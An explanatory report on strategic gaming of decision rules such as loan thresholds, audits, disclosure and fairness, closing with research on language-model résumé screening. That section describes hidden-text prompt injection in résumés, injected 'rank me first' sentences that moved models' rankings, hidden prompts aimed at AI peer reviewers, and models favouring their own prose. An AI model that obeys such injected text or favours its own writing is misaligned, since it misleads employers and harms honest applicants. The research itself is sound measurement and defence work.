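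A very harsh fine may not deter anyone either, because the law may cap it, applicants may be unable to pay it, or officials may be reluctant to impose it. If applicants expect to pay the fine of 890 only one time in ten, a 1% audit rate reduces the expected gain from lying only from 9 to about 8. Someone with no savings may have nothing to lose except the loan, and the bank would have to audit 90% of applications to deter them. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that when people differ in what they stand to lose, the best uniform audit rate deters only some of them, so a few remaining liars don't prove that the audits have failed.

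Once an audit rate is high enough to deter lying, raising it further only harms honest people and costs more. In the loan example with a fine of 80, auditing 30% of applications instead of 10% would deter nobody else but would wrongly accuse six honest applicants in every thousand instead of two.

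## Deciding how much of the rule to disclose

Audits can't stop gaming that involves no lies, so many institutions keep their rules secret. In the loan example, as long as applicants have no idea what the rule is, they don't respond to it, and the bank can set its threshold at 60 and make 41 good loans and no bad ones. A published threshold of 70 would be just as accurate, but qualified applicants would have to spend a total of 55 to reach it.

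But applicants usually know something about the rule. They compare results with friends, read advice online and remember what happened last time. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of SCHUFA, a German credit score with a secret formula. Campaigners tried to reconstruct the formula by asking the public to donate their data. If half the bank's applicants discover that the threshold is 60, the bank makes about five bad loans.

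A cautious bank might raise the threshold to 70 in case people find out what it is, and also keep it secret. Suppose applicants believe it is 65. Those who start at 60 to 64 pay to reach 65, and those at 65 to 69 do nothing because they think they already qualify. The bank refuses all ten, including the five who paid. It makes 31 loans, ten fewer than if it had published the threshold.

A better guess may not help. If applicants believe the threshold is 69, everyone scoring from 60 to 68 moves up to 69, and the bank still refuses all ten. Guessing too high does less harm. If they believe the threshold is 71, only the applicant at 60 gives up, and the other nine get their loans after raising their scores slightly more than necessary.

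### The price of opacity

Ghalme and colleagues measure this damage as the price of opacity. Let f be the real rule and f̂ the rule that subjects believe in. Then

price of opacity = error of f when subjects respond to f̂ − error of f when subjects respond to f.

When applicants believe the threshold is 65 but it is really 70, the decision-maker's error rate is 10/101, or about ten percentage points, higher than it would be if the rule were published.

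To find out when the price is positive, Ghalme and colleagues look at the people who get a different result depending on whether they know the rule. Call their share of the population E. All of them would get in under the published rule and fail under the secret one, because anyone who knows the rule will find an affordable way to satisfy it if there is one. Secrecy therefore improves accuracy only by keeping out unqualified people who would have gamed the published rule. Their share can't exceed e, the error rate of the published rule. Everyone else in E is qualified and loses out, so

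price of opacity ≥ E − 2e.

Secrecy is sure to hurt the decision-maker when E is more than twice e. With a threshold of 70, the published rule makes no mistakes (e is zero), so every decision that secrecy changes becomes a mistake. With a threshold of 60, the published rule makes ten bad loans, which secrecy can prevent. The case for secrecy is therefore strongest when the rule hasn't been trained to withstand gaming.

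E can be large even when subjects are almost right about the rule. Thresholds of 69 and 70 give different results for only one of the original scores, but the difference causes ten qualified applicants to lose their loans, because people stop raising their scores once they think they have reached the threshold.

Ghalme and colleagues found the same effect in simulations. Each simulated subject guessed the rule from some of its past decisions. With a single feature, the price of opacity was about 50 percentage points when subjects had seen only a few decisions. It levelled off at about 30 points after roughly 100 decisions, even though the subjects' guesses were by then very close to the real rule.

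They also used 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a website where people lend to each other, with features such as available credit and the number of credit inquiries. An ordinary linear rule was right 84% of the time when no applicants changed their features in response to it. Hardt and colleagues' strategy-robust algorithm did nearly as well when applicants knew the rule and responded to it. When they had to guess the rule, accuracy fell by about nine percentage points if they had seen few decisions, and by about four even with 4,096. With few decisions to learn from, roughly half of the qualified applicants who would have succeeded under the published rule failed under the secret one.

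Prosper's data also recorded who knew whom, so Ghalme and colleagues could simulate applicants who learned about the lender's rule only from their contacts. One applicant would have got a loan without changing anything, but nearly all of her contacts had failed to get one, so she changed her features and the lender turned her down. Another could have qualified with reasonable effort but had too few contacts to realise it.

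The lender in these simulations trains its rule as if applicants knew it, and then hides it. A lender that knew what applicants believed could train its rule for those beliefs instead, but secrecy might still be the worse choice. If the bank knew that its applicants believed the threshold was 65, it would still make at least five errors whatever secret threshold it chose. The simulations also used Prosper's own risk ratings as labels instead of repayment records, so the size of the effect among real borrowers is unknown.

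In the Kenyan experiment, disclosure raised the robust rule's error by about 11%. Payments rose smoothly with the score, so nobody could lose everything by stopping just short of a threshold.

### Telling part of the truth

A decision-maker can disclose only part of its rule. A lender can say that it ignores credit scores, or an employer can name one topic that will come up in the interview. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) studies announcements of this kind. Subjects begin with a shared belief about how likely each possible rule is. The decision-maker names a set of rules that includes the real one, and subjects rule out the rest. They then weigh their chance of acceptance against the effort or expense of changing their features.

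Suppose the bank's threshold is 61, but applicants think there is a 51% chance that it is 55, a 9% chance that it is 61 and a 40% chance that it is 80. The bank truthfully announces that it isn't 80. Applicants now put the chances at 85% for 55 and 15% for 61, so reaching 55 seems to be worth 8.5, and going on to 61 another 1.5. The applicant at 60 pays 1 to reach 61 and gets a loan. The applicant at 59 would have to pay 2, so they stay at 59. Nobody else below 60 thinks reaching 61 is worth the cost either, so the bank makes no errors.

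| What the bank says about its threshold of 61 | Good applicants refused | Bad loans |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 |
| It isn't 80 | 0 | 0 |
| It is 61 | 0 | 9 |

This is as accurate as publishing a threshold of 70, and qualified applicants spend only 1 instead of 55. But eight unqualified applicants spend a total of 36 to reach a score of 55 and get nothing. The bank told them the truth, knowing that they would draw the wrong conclusion from it. Once people compare results and work out that the threshold is 61, the trick also stops working, and the bank makes nine bad loans.

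In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, decisions are right 55% of the time under the best fully published rule, and 100% of the time under either the best announcement or no announcement. They also prove that, for a single score with a threshold, a decision-maker that cares only about not refusing qualified people can't do better than full disclosure. For one that cares only about not accepting unqualified people, saying nothing is at least as good as full disclosure, and a partial announcement sometimes beats both.

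To choose an announcement, the decision-maker has to know what subjects believe. The model assumes that they all believe the same thing. Even with that knowledge, finding the best announcement is NP-hard in general, although an efficient method exists when subjects consider a limited number of thresholds equally likely.

*Partial Fairness Awareness* (Lv, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applies partial disclosure to fairness constraints, such as a requirement to accept equal shares of two groups. People with more resources can exploit a public constraint, which may leave the groups further apart than having no constraint. If the constraint is secret, fewer qualified people succeed. The paper proposes publishing a list of possible constraints and letting applicants work out the real one by applying repeatedly. In its model, applicants' beliefs converge on the truth, so the constraint doesn't stay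 hidden for long. The method also needs people who can apply many times, which rules out most mortgage and university applications.

### When subjects know only past rules

Universities often publish last year's cut-off but can't say what this year's will be. Suppose the bank raises its threshold from 60 to 70 without telling anyone, and applicants rely on the old one. The ten applicants with scores from 60 to 69 see no reason to try to raise their scores, and the bank refuses them all.

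Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, analyse a decision-maker that judges one subject after another and updates its rule as it learns. Subjects can't see the current rule, so they respond to a weighted average of past ones. Each rule counts γ times as much as the one that followed it, where γ is between 0 and 1. Compared with announcing every rule, the guaranteed limit on the total number of mistakes is higher by a factor of roughly

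k/(1 − γ),

where k is the largest number of different starting points from which subjects can reach the same features. If γ is 0.9, memory alone contributes a factor of 10.

Memory matters because subjects keep aiming at features that used to be accepted, even after the decision-maker has found the right rule. The factor k arises because a secret rule can hide people's original features. Under a published rule, people who can't get accepted by changing their features have no reason to change them, so when the decision-maker refuses a qualified person, it sees that person's original features and can learn from the mistake. Under a secret rule, the same person may have changed their features in the hope of being accepted, and up to k sets of original features could explain what the decision-maker sees.

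Shao and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can avoid either factor in every case. These worst-case results assume that a perfect rule exists and that the decision-maker learns the true class of everyone it refuses. A bank rarely finds out whether the people it turned away would have repaid, so it would probably learn even more slowly.

### What people need to know to game a rule

The argument for secrecy assumes that disclosure would teach people how to game the rule. Cofone and Strandburg set out what has to be true for that to happen:

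- Subjects can change what the institution has disclosed. An employer that prefers tall people for stacking shelves can safely say so, because applicants can't grow. Short applicants can then object that they are better at filling the lower shelves.
- The change is worth its cost. A drug smuggler who knows that last-minute cash tickets attract attention could book early by card, but this may disrupt the business too much.
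- Subjects know enough to make the right combination of changes, when the rule depends on several features together.
- The disclosure tells them something they couldn't have guessed. Every borrower knows that lenders care about income, so only details of how it counts could help anyone game it.
- The change leaves them no more deserving of a good result than before, and doesn't just correct a mistake in the rule.

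Cofone and Strandburg conclude that institutions can usually disclose much of a rule. Where full disclosure would be risky, they recommend revealing the features but withholding the weights, as banks and credit bureaus already do. Cofone and Strandburg also warn that institutions have reasons to exaggerate the danger of gaming, since secrecy can hide bias or careless design. They add that an institution worried about gaming could invest in a rule that is harder to game.

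Their recommendation is in tension with the price of opacity, because it relies on people's ignorance of the weights to stop unqualified applicants from gaming the rule, and the same ignorance can make qualified applicants fall short. Which effect matters more depends on whether qualified applicants need to do anything to pass. If the bank relies on features that are hard to fake and keeps its threshold at 60, they pass without knowing the details of the rule, but if it raises the threshold to 70 because it expects gaming, ten of them need to know what to aim for.

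### Showing borrowers their scores

Disclosure can also help people improve. If points on the bank's score reflect real ability to repay, the bank gains its ten extra good borrowers only when applicants know what it rewards.

*Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2019) reports a field experiment on a modest form of disclosure, involving more than 400,000 customers of Sallie Mae, an American student lender. From June 2015, all of them could see their FICO score, the most common American credit score, on the lender's website, along with two reasons for it, such as a missed payment or a short credit history. Every three months, the lender emailed about 90% of the borrowers, chosen at random, to tell them that an updated score was available.

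The emails raised the share of borrowers who looked at their score in the first year by eight percentage points. After a year, 17.5% of the borrowers who got no emails had recently been at least 30 days late with a payment. Among those who got emails, the share was 0.7 percentage points lower, and the average credit score was 0.7 points higher. These differences are small partly because more than half of the borrowers who were sent emails never opened one. Homonoff and colleagues estimate that borrowers who looked at their score because of the emails became nine percentage points less likely to pay late, and that their scores rose by about eight points. These estimates assume that the emails worked only by getting people to look.

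The fall in late payments is better evidence of improvement than the rise in scores, since people can raise a score without becoming more reliable. That fall had faded by the end of the second year, although scores stayed higher. Late payments fell most, by 3.2 points, among borrowers who started with scores from 600 to 638. Those with the lowest scores, many of whom were already months behind on payments, responded much less.

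Borrowers never saw the FICO formula, so the experiment can't show what would happen if a lender published its weights. In a survey, those who got the emails were no better at naming ways to improve their credit, but they were less likely to overestimate their score. Learning their actual score may have been enough to make some of them pay on time. Only 3,511 people answered the survey, so this explanation is less certain than the effect on payments.

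### What the law requires

In the European Union, many institutions can no longer keep their decision rules completely secret. The main ruling is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the EU's Court of Justice. A phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet, which carried out the assessment, gave her information that suggested her credit was good and said trade secrecy allowed it to withhold the rest.

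EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision significantly affects them. The EU's Court of Justice held that this is a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the firm actually applied. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so a complex formula wouldn't be enough, but telling people how different data would have changed their result might be. A firm that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. The court ruled that EU law doesn't allow a blanket exclusion like the one in Austrian law, which generally denied access in such cases.

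Telling people how different data would have changed their result also shows them how to game the rule. If a bank tells an applicant who scored 68 that 70 would have been enough, it has disclosed its threshold. When a rule uses many features, each explanation reveals only a little of it, but people can pool what they learn. The judgment covers trade secrets and other people's data, but not gaming. A European lender would therefore be wise to train its rule on the assumption that applicants will eventually know it.

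Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation. It applies when a decision based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems significantly affects someone who considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The institution must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if a person made the final choice. Leaseurope, a European leasing federation, notes that systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

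The date from which Article 86 applies is open to dispute. The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026, along with most of the Act. In July 2026 an amendment postponed some of the rules on high-risk systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter will now apply to systems such as credit scoring from 2 December 2027. SRD Rechtsanwälte warns in *Digital Omnibus AI* against reading this as a general extension. Article 86 is in the ninth chapter, so on its face it already applies. But the provisions that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed, so one could argue that nobody can rely on Article 86 until December 2027. An institution that wants to be safe should be ready to give these explanations now.

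American law requires less. A lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific main reasons or say that the applicant can ask for them. Under Regulation B, a federal rule, the lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. But it doesn't have to reveal its weights or threshold, or say what would have changed the decision. Cofone and Strandburg add that employers and landlords have no general duty to disclose their criteria. An American refusal notice is therefore more like the short list of reasons on the Sallie Mae page than the explanation that the EU court described.

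### What to disclose at each level

A decision-maker can settle the question separately for each part of the rule, starting with the least risky.

| Part of the rule | What to disclose | What speaks for it | When to be careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The outcome the rule predicts and the decisions it affects | Subjects can't game the choice of outcome, but they can object to a bad one | Hardly ever |
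| Features | The full list, and where the data come from | People can correct errors and challenge unfair features, and can often guess the list anyway | When a feature is cheap to fake; check it or drop it |
| Weights | At least the direction and rough importance of each feature; exact weights if the rule is robust | Honest effort goes into the features that count | When the rule was trained only on data from before people responded |
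| Threshold | The exact figure, if qualified people have to move to reach it or if moving improves the outcome | Qualified people don't stop short or spend too much | When points are easy to fake and the threshold makes no allowance for it |

The last two rows depend on each other. Applicants who know the weights but not the threshold can tell which features to raise but not how far, while those who know only the threshold know what score they need but not which features would raise it. A bank that has raised its threshold to allow for gaming should therefore publish both. If it has not yet raised the threshold, it should retrain the rule before publishing.

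Some thresholds depend on who else applies, such as the admission cut-off at a university with a fixed number of places. The university can publish several years of past cut-offs and say whether it expects this year's to be higher, so that applicants don't aim for a single outdated figure.

Institutions can tell people that they check claims and what the penalty is for false ones, but they should keep the timing and targets of audits secret. When fish vendors in Chile could predict inspections, they learned to evade them.

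## Who pays for a rule that resists gaming

If the lender publishes the threshold of 70, qualified applicants know what score to aim for. But the ten who start with scores from 60 to 69 still have to spend a total of 55 to get loans, and with a threshold of 60 they would have spent nothing.

| Threshold | Bad loans | Unqualified applicants spend | Qualified applicants spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 55 | 0 |
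| 65 | 5 | 40 | 15 |
| 70 | 0 | 0 | 55 |

Raising the threshold leaves the total burden unchanged but shifts it from people who game their way in to people who deserved a loan anyway. The burden on qualified applicants for each bad loan prevented also grows as the threshold rises. Going from 60 to 61 prevents one bad loan and adds 1 to their burden, while going from 69 to 70 prevents one more and adds 10. The bank bears none of this burden, so it has little reason to notice it.

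### Social burden

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call this cost the social burden and define it as

the average, over qualified subjects, of the lowest cost c(x, x′) of reaching features x′ that the rule accepts.

The bank has 41 qualified applicants, so the social burden is 0 at a threshold of 60, about 0.37 (15/41) at 65 and about 1.34 (55/41) at 70. The measure counts the cost each qualified person would bear to be accepted, even if they give up, so it doesn't depend on people responding optimally. It leaves out unqualified people. Milli and colleagues point out that a loan can do lasting harm to someone who can't repay it, so making it easier to get may not help them.

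"The Social Cost of Strategic Classification" proves that, once people respond, any rule more accurate than the ordinary one also has a higher social burden, meaning the average effort qualified people need to be accepted. The proof assumes that looking worse takes no effort, and that looking better takes more effort the further a person moves towards features associated with good outcomes. Every rule is then equivalent to a threshold on the chance of a good outcome. As that threshold rises, accuracy climbs to a peak and then falls. The burden never falls, because a lenient threshold accepts everyone a stricter one would. The peak can't lie below the ordinary threshold, so any gain in accuracy requires a stricter rule.

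That leaves a range of reasonable thresholds, from 60 to 70 in the bank's case. Above 70, the bank makes more mistakes and qualified applicants bear a heavier burden. Most earlier research looked only at the two ends of the range, but Milli and colleagues argue that the right choice usually lies in between. After a natural disaster, for instance, the people who most need aid may find it very hard to change their features, but an aid organisation that ignores gaming will waste scarce supplies. A bank that simply retrains happens to end up at 65, where the burden is about a quarter of what it is at 70.

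The trade-off between accuracy and the burden on qualified people is weaker when rules differ in more than where they set a threshold. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) reports experiments on real data in which models of similar accuracy imposed very different burdens. The burden tended to be highest at middling accuracy and was consistently lower for the most accurate models. A designer should therefore train several models and compare their burdens before concluding that greater accuracy requires a greater burden.

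### Groups that start further back

Some groups bear a heavier burden than others. Suppose a group has only 20 qualified applicants, with scores from 60 to 79. To all reach a threshold of 70, they need to gain 55 points in total, the same as the original 41, but that averages 2.75 points per person instead of 1.34. Milli and colleagues give the example of an employer who treats grammatical errors in applications as a sign of carelessness. Non-native speakers make such errors for another reason, so good candidates among them look worse than equally good native speakers.

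A group can also face higher costs for the same change. If its members pay κ times as much as another group, and the qualified people in both start with the same features, the difference in burden is

(κ − 1) × burden of the group with lower costs.

When κ is 2, the difference is 0.37 at a threshold of 65 and 1.34 at 70. Milli and colleagues prove that raising the threshold increases this difference if the disadvantaged group has lower scores, under a mild condition on costs, and never reduces it if the group has higher costs.

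Milli and colleagues illustrated this with 301,536 American credit scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, and records of who later fell at least 90 days behind on a debt. Lenders typically offered their best rates to people with scores of 58 or higher. Black borrowers who repaid tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. When the researchers assumed a fixed cost for each point gained, the gap in burden between the two groups grew as they raised the threshold. It grew faster when they assumed that points cost black borrowers more, which is plausible because a higher income makes it easier to pay off debt.

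The scores and repayments are real, but the difficulty of raising a score is assumed, and nobody in the data was responding to a change in the threshold. Lenders were already using the scores, so some borrowers had probably raised theirs beforehand. The experiment is good evidence that qualified borrowers in the two groups start with different scores, but it doesn't measure the burden on either group.

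### One rule for groups with unequal costs

Unequal costs also affect who gets the wrong decision. Suppose the bank has a second group of 101 applicants with the same scores as the first, but each point they add costs them 2. A threshold of 70 rejects five qualified applicants from this high-cost group, while a threshold of 65 accepts five unqualified applicants from the low-cost group. Every threshold from 65 to 70 produces five errors, so the bank can choose only how they are divided between the groups.

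*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) proves that this pattern is general. Any rule worth using errs only by accepting unqualified people from the low-cost group and refusing qualified people from the high-cost group. Both errors add to the low-cost group's existing advantage. The result holds for almost any costs when people are judged on a single score, and for linear costs when they are judged on many features. It assumes that the decision-maker knows everyone's costs. It also assumes that one rule must apply to both groups, because institutions can rarely set different standards by group, especially when the law protects the characteristic that separates them.

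### How a subsidy can hurt both groups

Hu and colleagues prove that paying part of the high-cost group's expenses can leave both groups worse off, and the loan example shows how. Suppose the bank loses 20 on each bad loan and 21 for each qualified applicant it refuses. Without a subsidy, its best threshold is 65, where five bad loans cost it 100. If the bank pays half of the high-cost group's expenses, each point costs everyone 1, so a threshold of 70 makes no errors in either group. The bank pays 55 in subsidies and saves the 100 it would have lost on bad loans.

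In the high-cost group, a qualified applicant who starts at 64 used to pay 2 for one point and now pays 6 for six points. The applicant at 60 still pays 10. Nobody in the group pays less, and together they pay 55 instead of 30. In the low-cost group, qualified applicants pay 55 instead of 15, and five unqualified ones no longer get loans. Only the bank gains. It had kept its threshold down because the high-cost group couldn't reach a higher one, and the subsidy now lets them reach it.

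In Hu and colleagues' main example, a subsidy even causes some qualified people to be rejected. The decision-maker pays about 44% of the high-cost group's expenses for raising their scores, but also raises the acceptance threshold from 0.398 to 0.546 on a scale of 0 to 1. Qualified members of that group with initial scores between 0.3 and 0.348 were accepted before the subsidy and are now rejected. By the example's formulas, a member who starts at 0.35 now has to spend 0.99 to gain an acceptance worth 1, up from 0.47 before the subsidy.

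These examples prove that a subsidy can backfire, but not that it usually will. In another of them, the subsidy covers less than 1% of costs and hardly moves the threshold. Hu and colleagues suggest that a conscientious decision-maker can avoid the problem by classifying people as it did before the subsidy. That may be expensive, because if the bank kept its threshold at 65, the subsidy would let five unqualified members of the high-cost group reach it too.

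The effect of a subsidy also depends on what it pays for. *To Give or Not to Give?* (2025) analyses a subsidy for recourse, meaning the steps a rejected person can take to earn acceptance, while the cost of manipulation stays the same. As the subsidy grows, the social cost to both groups falls towards zero, and so does the difference between them. This result follows partly from the model's assumptions, since a full subsidy makes recourse free. But a bank gets better borrowers if it helps people pay off debts, while helping them open unneeded accounts only raises their scores.

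### When the effort is real improvement

Milli and colleagues consider only gaming, but they accept that the burden on qualified people may be tolerable if the same rule leads unqualified people to improve. In Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's model, the stricter threshold leads more unqualified people to improve, if improving is not too hard, but it also makes more qualified people manipulate their features to be accepted.

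However, the benefit and the burden fall on different people. An applicant who starts at 65 and would have repaid anyway gains nothing from someone else's progress. The bank should also check whether it needs the higher threshold. If its points reflect real ability to repay, it can stay at 60, where the burden is zero and both sides gain. Both sides can also gain under the causal rules that Góis and colleagues studied.

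Alhanouti and Naghizadeh also examine a firm that must treat two groups fairly, by accepting either equal shares of each group or equal shares of the qualified people in each. Firms usually meet such a requirement by lowering the threshold for the disadvantaged group and raising it for the other. The lower threshold gives the disadvantaged group less reason to improve. In simulations based on American credit scores, a firm that ignored people's responses sharply lowered the threshold for African American applicants to equalise acceptance rates. Many of them then got in by default or by manipulation, and fewer improved. Acceptance rates were still unequal, because the firm had calculated them before anyone responded. A firm that anticipated the responses lowered the threshold only modestly, and more people in both groups ended up qualified.

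These results assume that the firm may set a separate threshold for each group, which Hu and colleagues rule out. They also assume that improvement always makes a person qualified. The simulations give both groups the same costs, which removes the inequality that Hu and colleagues study. They probably also exaggerate how much effort can raise a score. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh cite evidence that real improvement adds 45 to 85 points to a credit score, on a scale from 300 to 850. In the simulation, improvement adds at least 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1.

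In their work on partial disclosure, Lv and colleagues prove that keeping the fairness requirement secret increases the burden of manipulation on both groups, because people can't tell what they need to reach and waste effort on the wrong changes.

### Similar people who pay different amounts

Even within one group, almost identical people can spend very different amounts in response to the same rule. At a threshold of 70, the applicant at 60 spends 10, while the applicant at 59 gives up and spends nothing. Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, prove that any fixed threshold high enough to keep some people out creates a jump like this. They propose drawing the threshold at random from a distribution, and they use linear programming to choose the one that keeps errors as low as possible.

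Suppose the bank picks a threshold from 65 to 74, each equally likely, and announces the result. The average costs of neighbouring applicants then differ by at most 1, instead of 10, but the bank makes 2.5 errors on average instead of none. The method assumes that people learn the threshold before they respond, and that their costs depend only on how far they raise their chance of a good outcome. It also assigns zero cost to people who give up, so a designer has to check separately that similar people have similar chances of acceptance. Zuo and Khalili show that the same kind of random threshold can keep both costs and chances of acceptance similar for similar people.

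A promise to treat similar people alike can change how people game a rule. Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Independent Manipulation*, model subjects who look for accepted people similar to themselves and copy them. In simulations on seven data sets, classifiers trained on the assumption that subjects act independently typically lost 2% to 4% of their accuracy when subjects copied each other. Training on simulated copying recovered much of the loss. The simulated subjects can copy only the accepted people they can see, and those who see none do nothing. If real applicants behave like this, qualified people who know nobody with a loan will miss out on one, however easy the necessary changes are.

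### What an auditor should ask for

An auditor should measure how much it costs qualified people in each group to be accepted, before and after the institution hardened its rule against gaming. The table shows these costs for the bank's two groups of 101 applicants.

| | Low-cost group, threshold 60 | Low-cost group, threshold 70 | High-cost group, threshold 60 | High-cost group, threshold 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
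| Qualified applicants who pass without changing anything | 41 | 31 | 41 | 31 |
| Qualified applicants who pay to pass | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Qualified applicants who miss out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Total that qualified applicants spend | 0 | 55 | 0 | 30 |
| Social burden per qualified applicant | 0 | 1.34 | 0 | 2.68 |
| Bad loans | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Comparing spending alone would be misleading. The high-cost group spends less at 70 because five of its qualified members have given up, but each of them loses a loan worth 10, and the group's social burden is twice as high.

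Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden*, warn against other shortcuts. They split a group's burden into two parts:

burden = share of qualified people the rule would refuse as they are × average cost to those people of getting accepted.

Comparing only one part of the burden can hide a difference between groups. The low-cost group and the group with 20 qualified applicants have the same average cost, 5.5 per person who has to move, but the rule would refuse about a quarter of the qualified people in one and half in the other. It would refuse the same share of qualified people in the low-cost and high-cost groups, but their average costs differ. An auditor should also ask for each group's burden, not just the gap, since a rule can close the gap by raising the burden on every group. Barrainkua and colleagues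 developed a training method that reduced every group's burden in tests on real data without lowering overall accuracy.

To fill in this table, an institution needs scores from before it introduced the rule, a separate estimate of costs for each group, and repayment data from a random sample of applicants it would normally refuse.

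## When the judge is a language model

The rules described so far score numbers, such as an income or a count of phone calls, and most of those numbers take some effort to change. Employers now also use language models to read résumés and cover letters and to decide which applicants a recruiter sees first. Applicants have language models too, so writing polished, tailored prose takes them almost no effort. And because a language model takes instructions in ordinary language, an applicant can slip in text addressed to the model. Security researchers call this prompt injection and call the people who do it attackers, but an applicant who does it is gaming the system to get a job rather than trying to make it fail.

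### Hidden text in real résumés

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, counted how often applicants hide text in their résumés. They used 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a company that sells recruiting software. Of these, 83,277 came from a product that matches applicants to jobs and dated from July 2024 to November 2025. The other 113,405 came from employers' applicant-tracking systems and went back to July 2019.

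When a file contains hidden text, what a person sees on the page differs from what a computer extracts. Zhang and colleagues built two detectors to look for this difference. The first uses simple rules to find text that a reader could hardly see, then uses a language model to classify each passage as a deliberate attempt to influence screening or an accident of formatting. The second uses a model that can read images to compare the pages with the extracted text and identify what is missing from the pages. They ran both detectors on 62,029 résumés and checked some of the results by hand.

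| Which detector flagged the résumé | Résumés | Checked by hand | Had deliberately hidden text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Only the rule-based one | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Only the image-based one | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

The rule-based detector could process the whole collection for about $20, compared with $2,680 for the other detector, so the main count used the rule-based one. It flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%. The rate was 1.19% in the matching product and 0.91% in the tracking systems.

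Zhang and colleagues call their 1% estimate a lower bound because the detector misses some cases. But the hand check implies that about 14% of the résumés the detector flags are false alarms. And a sample of 100 is too small to show that the detectors missed few cases. If 1% of the résumés that passed both detectors contained hidden text, the true rate would be roughly double the estimate, but a sample of 100 would still include no such résumés about 37% of the time. The estimate is therefore a good guide to the scale of the practice but not a precise count.

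More than 90% of the flagged résumés contained no commands. Applicants mostly hid lists of skills, and some hid credentials, work experience or requirements copied from the job advertisement. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because many screening systems sort a résumé into fields such as skills and education before matching these against the job. A command probably gets lost in the sorting, while a hidden skill ends up in the right field.

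This also explains why general-purpose detectors of prompt injection did badly on résumés. Two of them look mainly for commands and found only 5% and 7% of known cases. A third found 87%, but fewer than 1% of its alarms were correct.

In the tracking systems, the share of résumés with hidden text stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023. Applicants were already hiding keywords from human readers before language models became common in screening, presumably to get past keyword searches. The share rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. Zhang and colleagues suspect that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and fear of getting caught caused the fall, but their data can't test either explanation. In the matching product, the rate also fell, but the number of résumés with hidden text kept growing because more people applied.

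The résumés came without hiring decisions, so the count can't show whether hiding text helped anyone.

### What one added sentence can do

In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment in which two language models ranked ten invented applicants for an IT support job. They then added one sentence to a résumé and had the models rank the applicants again. The sentence either praised the applicant or told the model to rank the applicant first, without adding any qualifications. In some pools, all ten applicants had five years of experience. In others, half had five years and half had ten. The table shows how many places the applicant gained on average when nobody else added a sentence.

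| Candidate who added the sentence | DeepSeek-V3.2, praise | DeepSeek-V3.2, command | GPT-4o-mini, praise | GPT-4o-mini, command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten equal candidates | 4.2 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Ten years' experience, mixed pool | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Five years' experience, mixed pool | 3.0 | 6.5 | 0.0 | 2.6 |

The average rank among ten candidates is 5.5, so a candidate equal to the others can gain at most 4.5 places on average. A gain of 4.2 means DeepSeek-V3.2 put the candidate first almost every time.

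Baxi and colleagues conclude that the trick works less well when candidates differ in quality, and that weaker candidates only occasionally overtake stronger ones. This seems to understate the effect of commands given to DeepSeek-V3.2. If the five more experienced candidates normally take the top five places, a less experienced one starts eighth on average. Gaining 6.5 places would move that candidate to first or second.

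The gain shrank as more candidates added the sentence. Among equal candidates judged by DeepSeek-V3.2, it came close to zero once about 80% of them did so. This is partly because ten candidates share ten places in the ranking and can't all move up. An employer that interviews everyone above a fixed score would not have this protection, because all the scores could rise together.

If about 1% of applicants hide text, a job with 100 applicants will typically have one who does, and the added sentence worked best in that situation. But most real applicants who hide text use keywords, and Baxi and colleagues tested only praise and commands.

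Researchers have tried the same thing on peer reviewers. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) lists 18 manuscripts with concealed instructions for any language model that a reviewer might use. Fifteen asked for a favourable review or for acceptance, and three detailed the strengths that the review should praise. These researchers used commands, whereas most job applicants used keywords, perhaps because papers don't go through a keyword search before reaching a reviewer. The list does not show whether any of the instructions influenced a review.

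### A preference for prose written by models

Applicants who hide nothing can also gain from how a language model judges their writing. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 résumés people had written before language models were in wide use, and had several models rewrite each résumé's opening summary using the facts in the rest of it. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human one, with neither labeled.

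The larger models favoured their own summaries over human ones by 67 to 82 percentage points, after statistical adjustment for writing quality. A gap of 82 points means a model picked its own version 91% of the time and the human version 9%. Xu and colleagues also asked people to judge some of the pairs. The models tended to choose their own summaries even when people thought the human one was better.

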